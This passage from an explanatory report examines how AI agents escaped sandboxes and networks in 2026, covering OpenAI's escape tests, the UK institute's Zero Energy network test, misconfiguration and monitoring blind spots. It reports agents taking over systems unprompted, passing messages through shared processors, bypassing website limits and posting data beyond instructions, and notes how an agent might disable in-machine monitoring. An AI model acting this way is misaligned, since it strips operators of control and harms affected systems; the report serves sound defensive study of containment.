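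One agent took a route much like the one through Artifactory. It used a connection the firewall permitted to reach an authentication service, then made that service fetch an outside web address. The firewall enforced its rule correctly, but the rule left this indirect path open. In other tests, agents exchanged messages through shared processors, as described earlier.

OpenAI told the agents to look for vulnerabilities and gave some of them source code and technical documentation. An agent that escaped during ordinary work would usually start with less information. But the agents that took over Artifactory in the summer also found previously unknown flaws, although nobody had asked them to attack it. Access to design information probably makes a break-in faster and easier, so the October results are better evidence that these boundaries had vulnerabilities than of how quickly an unaided agent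 would find them. Without a count of failed attempts, the results also can't show how often a single agent would succeed.

OpenAI also cautions that its research environments differ from those where customers use its models, partly because models in development may not have finished their safety training. This makes unprompted escape attempts more likely in research, but it does not affect how secure the virtual machines were.

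The tests led to patches, tighter network restrictions and more monitoring. OpenAI also worked with the maintainers of Kata Containers, gVisor and Moby/Docker to fix vulnerabilities the agents had found. Other operators use these open-source projects to isolate software. gVisor was among the standard components that had held up in Anthropic's experience. A flaw in gVisor does not prove that an agent could escape through it alone, but a good record against earlier attackers is less reassuring once agents can search for flaws on this scale.

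Finding many flaws also leaves open how many remain. Ecologists face the same problem when they estimate a population of fish from two catches. If one team of agents finds *a* flaws, a second finds *b*, and *m* appear on both lists, the estimated total is

*N = a × b / m*

Suppose the teams find 20 and 15 flaws, with 10 in common. Together they have found 25 of an estimated 30, so about five remain undiscovered. The estimate assumes that the teams search independently and that every flaw is equally easy to find. Copies of one model tend to find the same flaws, which makes the overlap, *m*, too large and the estimate too low. An operator would get a more realistic figure from teams that used different models, or from a team of agents and a team of people.

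### A hardened network with no planted way in

In December, the UK's AI Security Institute published a test of a whole network instead of a single sandbox. The institute wanted to find out whether models could discover and exploit a path through a simulated company network with no intentional weaknesses (*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). The network, called Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the institute built it with the security company SpecterOps and that the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

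| Model | Runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The fastest run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The model succeeded in all 12 runs, but it may not always succeed, since a model with a true success rate of 78% would have about a 5% chance of the same result. Even so, a company could hardly rely on a network that an attacker can break into 78% of the time for a few hundred dollars.

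According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the conditions favoured the models. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, and the network had automated controls but no security team to respond. A configuration error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute intended. They had no login credentials, but the institute says they effectively began like an attacker who already had a foothold.

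The head start makes the test more relevant to an employer worried about its own agents, because an agent at work normally begins inside the network. The lack of defenders is a bigger limitation. The models took a median of 15 hours, so staff could have had many chances to interrupt them, but the test cannot show whether the models' activity would have alerted anyone. The network also lacked cloud services and real users and was smaller than most corporate networks, which gave the models fewer ways in but also less to search through.

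Zero Energy is close to the fair test of a well-built boundary suggested earlier, and both Astra models got past the boundary. Both did what the institute called "original and experimental security research", forming hypotheses and building their own tools. The institute had not seen this in its earlier simulated networks. In April, Mythos Preview had become the first model to finish a smaller, weakly defended network with a planted route.

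Unlike in July, the institute kept internet access off throughout the Zero Energy runs, so agents that took over the simulated network had no permitted route to anyone else's systems. An operator who cannot trust a test network's internal controls can limit the harm by disconnecting the whole network, but many office agents would be useless without outside connections.

### How much misconfiguration explains

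Familiar engineering failures explain some of these escapes much better than others. Many began with a setup mistake, and OpenAI stressed that the Irregular incident did not involve a sophisticated escape or an unknown flaw.

| Case | What let the agents through | Would correct configuration have been enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular's exercises | An accidental internet connection | Yes |
| Name lookups in September | A gap in a filter | Yes |
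| UK institute's exercises in July | Deliberate internet access without limits on its use | Only with a stricter design |
| Publication on GitHub | A vulnerability in the sandbox | Unclear |
| Hugging Face incident | Excessive permissions, exposed credentials and software flaws | Only for some steps |
| OpenAI's October tests | Unknown software flaws and indirect routes | Not for the unknown flaws |
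| Zero Energy | Weaknesses nobody planted, plus extra initial access | Unclear |

The term "misconfiguration" is more useful when it refers only to a setting that differs from what the operator intended. A broader definition that included every permission that later proves harmful would also cover the July exercises, but it would explain very little. Under the narrower definition, misconfiguration accounts for the incidents at Irregular and in September and for many of the benchmark's easier tasks, but not for the escapes from virtual machines in October.

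Misconfiguration, even where it is the right explanation, is only mildly reassuring, because specialists, including Irregular, whose business is testing AI models, keep making such mistakes. The UK institute's configuration error persisted through five months of work on a network meant to be secure. Two of the four unintended routes in the container-escape benchmark relied on default login credentials that its designers had left in place, and OpenAI's September error came after the company had begun tightening its network. If 1% of environments contain a serious error, a company with 200 independent environments has about an 87% chance of having at least one.

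More capable agents also turn more of these errors into escapes. A forgotten connection may do no harm for years if the software inside the sandbox never looks for it. Marchand and colleagues describe a 2024 test in which OpenAI's o1 model found a misconfigured service on the computer running the test and used it to read protected files. Escapes could therefore become more frequent even if operators make mistakes at the same rate as before.

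Operators can look for configuration errors before an agent does. A program inside the sandbox could try a list of forbidden connections and refuse to start the agent if any worked. This check would probably have caught Irregular's accidental connection, though it might have missed a subtler gap like the one in September. Operators can also have agents search for errors, as OpenAI did in October, and can give them source code and documentation that an attacker may lack. Neither method helps much when the sandbox is configured as designed but the design permits too much.

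### Why successful containment is hard to see

These cases come from a lopsided record, because companies and journalists have good reason to report an escape, but few publish the number of sessions in which a sandbox worked. Even an exact count of escapes cannot give a failure rate without that number. Five escapes would be alarming in 1,000 sessions but might be a good result in a billion.

Outsiders have had little opportunity to check whether sandboxes hold. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) counts only two assessments in which independent evaluators worked inside a leading AI company. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks testing some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In July and August, staff from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying how agents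 had behaved in the Hugging Face incident. Neither was a general inspection of the boundaries around the agents.

A long record without escapes would also need careful reading. If *n* independent sessions pass without one, a common rule puts the highest plausible escape rate, with 95% confidence, at about

*3 / n*

An operator would need 30,000 such sessions to support a claim that fewer than one in 10,000 ends in an escape. But that rate depends on both how often agents try to escape and how well the boundary holds. If agents tried in only one session in 1,000, the operator would need about 30 million sessions to test the boundary against 30,000 attempts. Telling agents to escape takes far fewer sessions, because nearly every session then tests the boundary.

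Some successes are public, but they apply to particular models. Zero Energy withstood every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, and then failed against both Astra models. The institute notes that Sol might also have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions. Similarly, Mythos Preview solved container tasks that the best models of a few months earlier had never solved. Operators therefore need to retest a sandbox before running a more capable model in it.

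Charnock and colleagues recommend that outside evaluators continuously examine the security controls and permissions around companies' internal agents, including whether agents can get past them, and publish detailed reports at least quarterly. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to giving evaluators this kind of inside access. If the reports also counted the attempts each boundary blocked, outsiders could begin to estimate how often containment works.

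## What tight containment costs in usefulness

The UK's AI Security Institute could keep the internet off during its Zero Energy test because the agents' task needed nothing from outside, but most work needs some outside access. Isolation restricts that access and also slows software down. Airlock's extra virtual machine lengthened the average task by only 7–11%, so for most operators the lost access will matter more than the lost speed.

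### Training on a stored copy of the web

In October 2026 OpenAI removed live internet access from all training of its most advanced models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training*, reports that the models now browse and search a stored copy of the web.

An agent with only a stored copy of a website can read it but cannot do anything that needs the live site to respond. For example, it can find the prices a company published last month, but not check today's, open an account, fill in a form or post a message. Some of these actions had caused trouble. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Claude submitted real forms and worked around restrictions on websites. Anthropic cut live web access for its internal evaluations on 9 October. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed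 US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI agents found public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online, which went beyond their instructions. With a stored copy, they could have found the information but not posted it.

A stored copy of the web also keeps the agent's requests private, because they stay on the operator's own computers as long as the store never fetches a missing page from the live web. On the live web, even an agent that only reads pages reveals something to each site it contacts.

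Some pages will be missing, however. If each page is in the store with probability *c*, independently of the others, and a task needs *k* particular pages, the chance that all of them are there is

*cᵏ*

A store that holds 95% of the pages an agent might need would have every page for a 20-page task only 36% of the time. This estimate is pessimistic, because an agent can often use another page with the same information. Missing pages can also affect safety, since impossible tasks have led agents to probe their surroundings. In training, an operator can collect the pages first and then write tasks that can be completed with them. A business can't do this because it doesn't know in advance what its customers will ask.

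OpenAI has kept some outside connections because, according to Constantin, its tests need them to run and staff need them to monitor the tests. The company plans to keep training offline until it has better safeguards.

### What the pauses stopped

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then checked each workload separately before letting it resume. It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. The pause after the name-lookup incident in September lasted 11 days.

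In August, OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". A significant number of workloads had yet to move to the new environments, and OpenAI moved safety and alignment research first.

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and work on customer products continued during the summer. The September pause did not affect ChatGPT or the service that lets other companies use OpenAI's models. But OpenAI said it would not restart the training run in which the model had got online, so it had to begin a new one.

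The two pauses lasted 25 days in total, but this is a poor measure of the drawbacks of offline training. OpenAI presumably spent much of that time finding holes and rebuilding systems, which would have been less disruptive if it had isolated its research earlier. Models would also get less practice with live websites, a lasting drawback that may not become apparent until people use those models.

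Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide security effort that began in April, before the summer's incidents. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and product teams paused most new features. Some researchers left model training to work on safeguards and security. The company's computing clusters now block outgoing traffic by default. Anthropic also paused higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks after the incidents and had not resumed all of it by the end of August.

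### How a boundary can reduce interruptions

Isolation can also make an agent more useful, because people do not have to supervise it as closely. Claude Code's users approved about 93% of its permission requests, and Anthropic found that the more requests people saw, the less attention they paid to each. Adding a sandbox cut the requests by 84%, because the agent could work inside it without asking.

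An 84% reduction leaves 16 of every 100 requests. Someone who used to spend ten seconds on each of 100 requests could spend about a minute on each of the 16 in the same total time. The reduction is a better measure of convenience than of safety, because Anthropic's figures do not show whether people actually take more care. The remaining requests are also probably harder to judge, because they are more likely to involve actions outside the sandbox.

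A simple model explains why a boundary can allow more unattended work. Suppose that an operator will accept an average loss of *L* per day, that each step the agent takes has a probability *h* of doing harm, and that a harmful step costs *D*. The agent can then take *n* unattended steps per day, where

*n ≤ L / (h × D)*

Suppose an operator accepts an average loss of $1,000 a day, and one in 100,000 of the agent's steps is harmful. If a harmful step could ruin a database worth $1 million, the agent can take 100 steps a day. If a sandbox confines the agent to a project folder that costs $5,000 to restore, the limit rises to 20,000 steps a day because each mistake costs less, even though the agent is no more reliable. An average can hide a rare disaster, though, so an operator who could not survive losing the database should not rely on this calculation.

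Anthropic provides a ready-made container for Claude Code so that programmers can leave it to work without approving each action. The company also found that experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but interrupt the agent more often while it works. These users watch for signs that the agent is going off course instead of checking every step. Anthropic expects this kind of oversight to become harder as agents write more complicated commands and people run several agents at once.

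Relaxing supervision also offsets some of the safety that the boundary provides. In the earlier illustration, adding a reviewer cut the failure rate from 2% to 0.34%. If the operator removes the reviewer because the boundary seems strong enough, the rate goes back to 2%, about six times as high. The extra unattended work may be worth the higher failure rate, but the operator should weigh one against the other.

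### What isolation hides from security staff

Many companies run endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which monitors programs' behavior for signs of an attack. Claude Cowork's virtual machine kept this software out, so EDR could detect that the virtual machine was running but could not inspect the programs inside it. This is a particular problem for companies that must show regulators or customers that they monitor every computer.

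Administrators can only retrieve event logs after the fact. If staff collected them once a day, the average delay before anyone could read about an event would be 12 hours.

A company could install security software inside the virtual machine, but an agent with root access there might switch it off. The company could instead record activity at the boundary, where the agent cannot change the record. The record would include the files that cross the boundary and the connections the agent makes, but not what the agent does with the files inside the machine. Anthropic routes tool calls in its products through proxies that can inspect the results before the model reads them. This restores some visibility, but not into individual programs, which EDR software normally monitors.

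Live monitoring also needs a connection through the boundary, which is one reason OpenAI cannot isolate its tests completely. That connection can be a weakness, since in October OpenAI's agents found flaws in logging and monitoring services. Sending logs through a data diode would stop anything from coming back in, but an agent could still put data into its logs, so the computer that receives them needs isolation too.

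### Three tasks with different access

The protection isolation can provide depends on what the agent needs for its work. The table compares three tasks by the kinds of harm described at the start, assuming that each boundary works as intended.

| | Closed coding task | Research from stored pages | Office agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | A copy of the code and a fixed set of packages | Stored pages and a place to write the answer | Customer records it can change, and outgoing email |
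| Data leaving | Prevented, except through the finished code | Prevented, except through the answer | Prevented only for destinations the work does not need |
| Damage inside the permitted area | Confined to a copy that staff can discard | Mostly limited to a wrong answer | Limited to the records the agent may change |
| Reaching other systems | Prevented | Prevented | Prevented for systems the work does not need |

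The coding task loses the least from isolation. If the agent deletes everything, staff can start again from the original. The finished code is the main remaining danger because it may later run somewhere with more access, so someone has to review or test it first. The packages also have to come from a store that cannot forward requests, unlike the one OpenAI used.

When isolated, the research agent loses current information but can still do a lot of useful work, such as comparing published studies. Isolation does not make its answer more likely to be true. An attacker could still mislead the agent by planting text in a page before the operator copies it, and a reader might then act on the answer. But the planted text could not make the agent send private files directly to the attacker.

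Isolation protects least against the wholesaler's sales agent. The agent has to email customers and change their records, so isolation cannot stop it from emailing the wrong figures or entering a false payment. Isolation can still keep it away from the payroll system, and backups can make some damage reversible, though a sent email is harder to undo. The company could let an isolated agent draft each message and have a separate program send it after the manager approves, but then the manager has to read every message carefully.

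Anthropic notes that a business can use an agent far more widely if the agent can only read a database than if it can also change it. The wholesaler might therefore have one agent prepare reports from many customers' records, and make changes through another agent that can open only one customer's record at a time.

### Whether the connections stay closed

Sceptics doubt that companies will keep agents this restricted. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy expected competition to make heavy containment impractical. Competition could also lead a company to reopen connections it has closed, because a competitor's agent might have access that its own agent lacks.

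Anthropic's history offers some support for this view. The company says its developers are more productive with the wider access it now gives Claude. It also says that once agents can do the work of a person or a team, people give up more by not using them, until the balance "tips heavily toward adoption", provided the products can be made safe. Anthropic also moved part of Cowork out of its virtual machine to make the product more reliable. NVIDIA's testers found that some operators never close the connections at all.

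There is also political pressure not to slow down. Condon reports that President Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was ahead of China. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have slowed or paused some training and releases, but neither is stopping.

However, both companies closed connections in 2026 and accepted delays to do it. Anthropic's effort began before its incidents became public, so bad publicity can't be the whole explanation. Anthropic also withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release in April because it judged the possible damage too great.

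The strictest isolation applies to research, where agents don't have to do tasks for customers, such as sending email. In November, OpenAI said it contains models in sandboxes during research, closely monitors models that staff use, and protects against misuse and misalignment in models that the public uses. This division is reasonable while models are still in safety training, but it makes OpenAI's offline training weak evidence of whether companies would accept similar limits on a product.

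Supporters of boundaries can reply that an operator can give an otherwise closed agent access for one task and withdraw it afterwards. For example, Anthropic asks organisations that test its pre-release models for hacking ability to allow no internet access by default. The only permitted outside connection is to the model itself, and testers should check this before every evaluation. If a particular test needs the internet, Anthropic works with the tester to decide whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that exceeds its declared scope.

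For the wholesaler, task-by-task access could greatly reduce the damage from a single bad session. If the company has 10,000 customers and each session can open only one record, an agent that follows a planted instruction exposes one customer instead of all of them. Limiting the time helps less. An agent that can send email for only five minutes of an eight-hour day, about 1% of the time, can still follow a planted instruction during those five minutes.

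Someone also has to decide whether to grant each permission. If 500 agents each made 20 requests a day and a person spent 30 seconds on each, the reviews would take about 83 staff hours a day. Staff would soon approve requests as readily as Claude Code's users did. A large company would therefore need fixed rules that give each type of task a standard set of permissions, narrow enough to meaningfully restrict the agents.

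Temporary access can also become permanent by accident. If staff have a 2% chance of forgetting to withdraw each grant, there is about an 87% chance that at least one of 100 grants stays open. Grants that expire automatically avoid this, because keeping a connection open requires a new decision.
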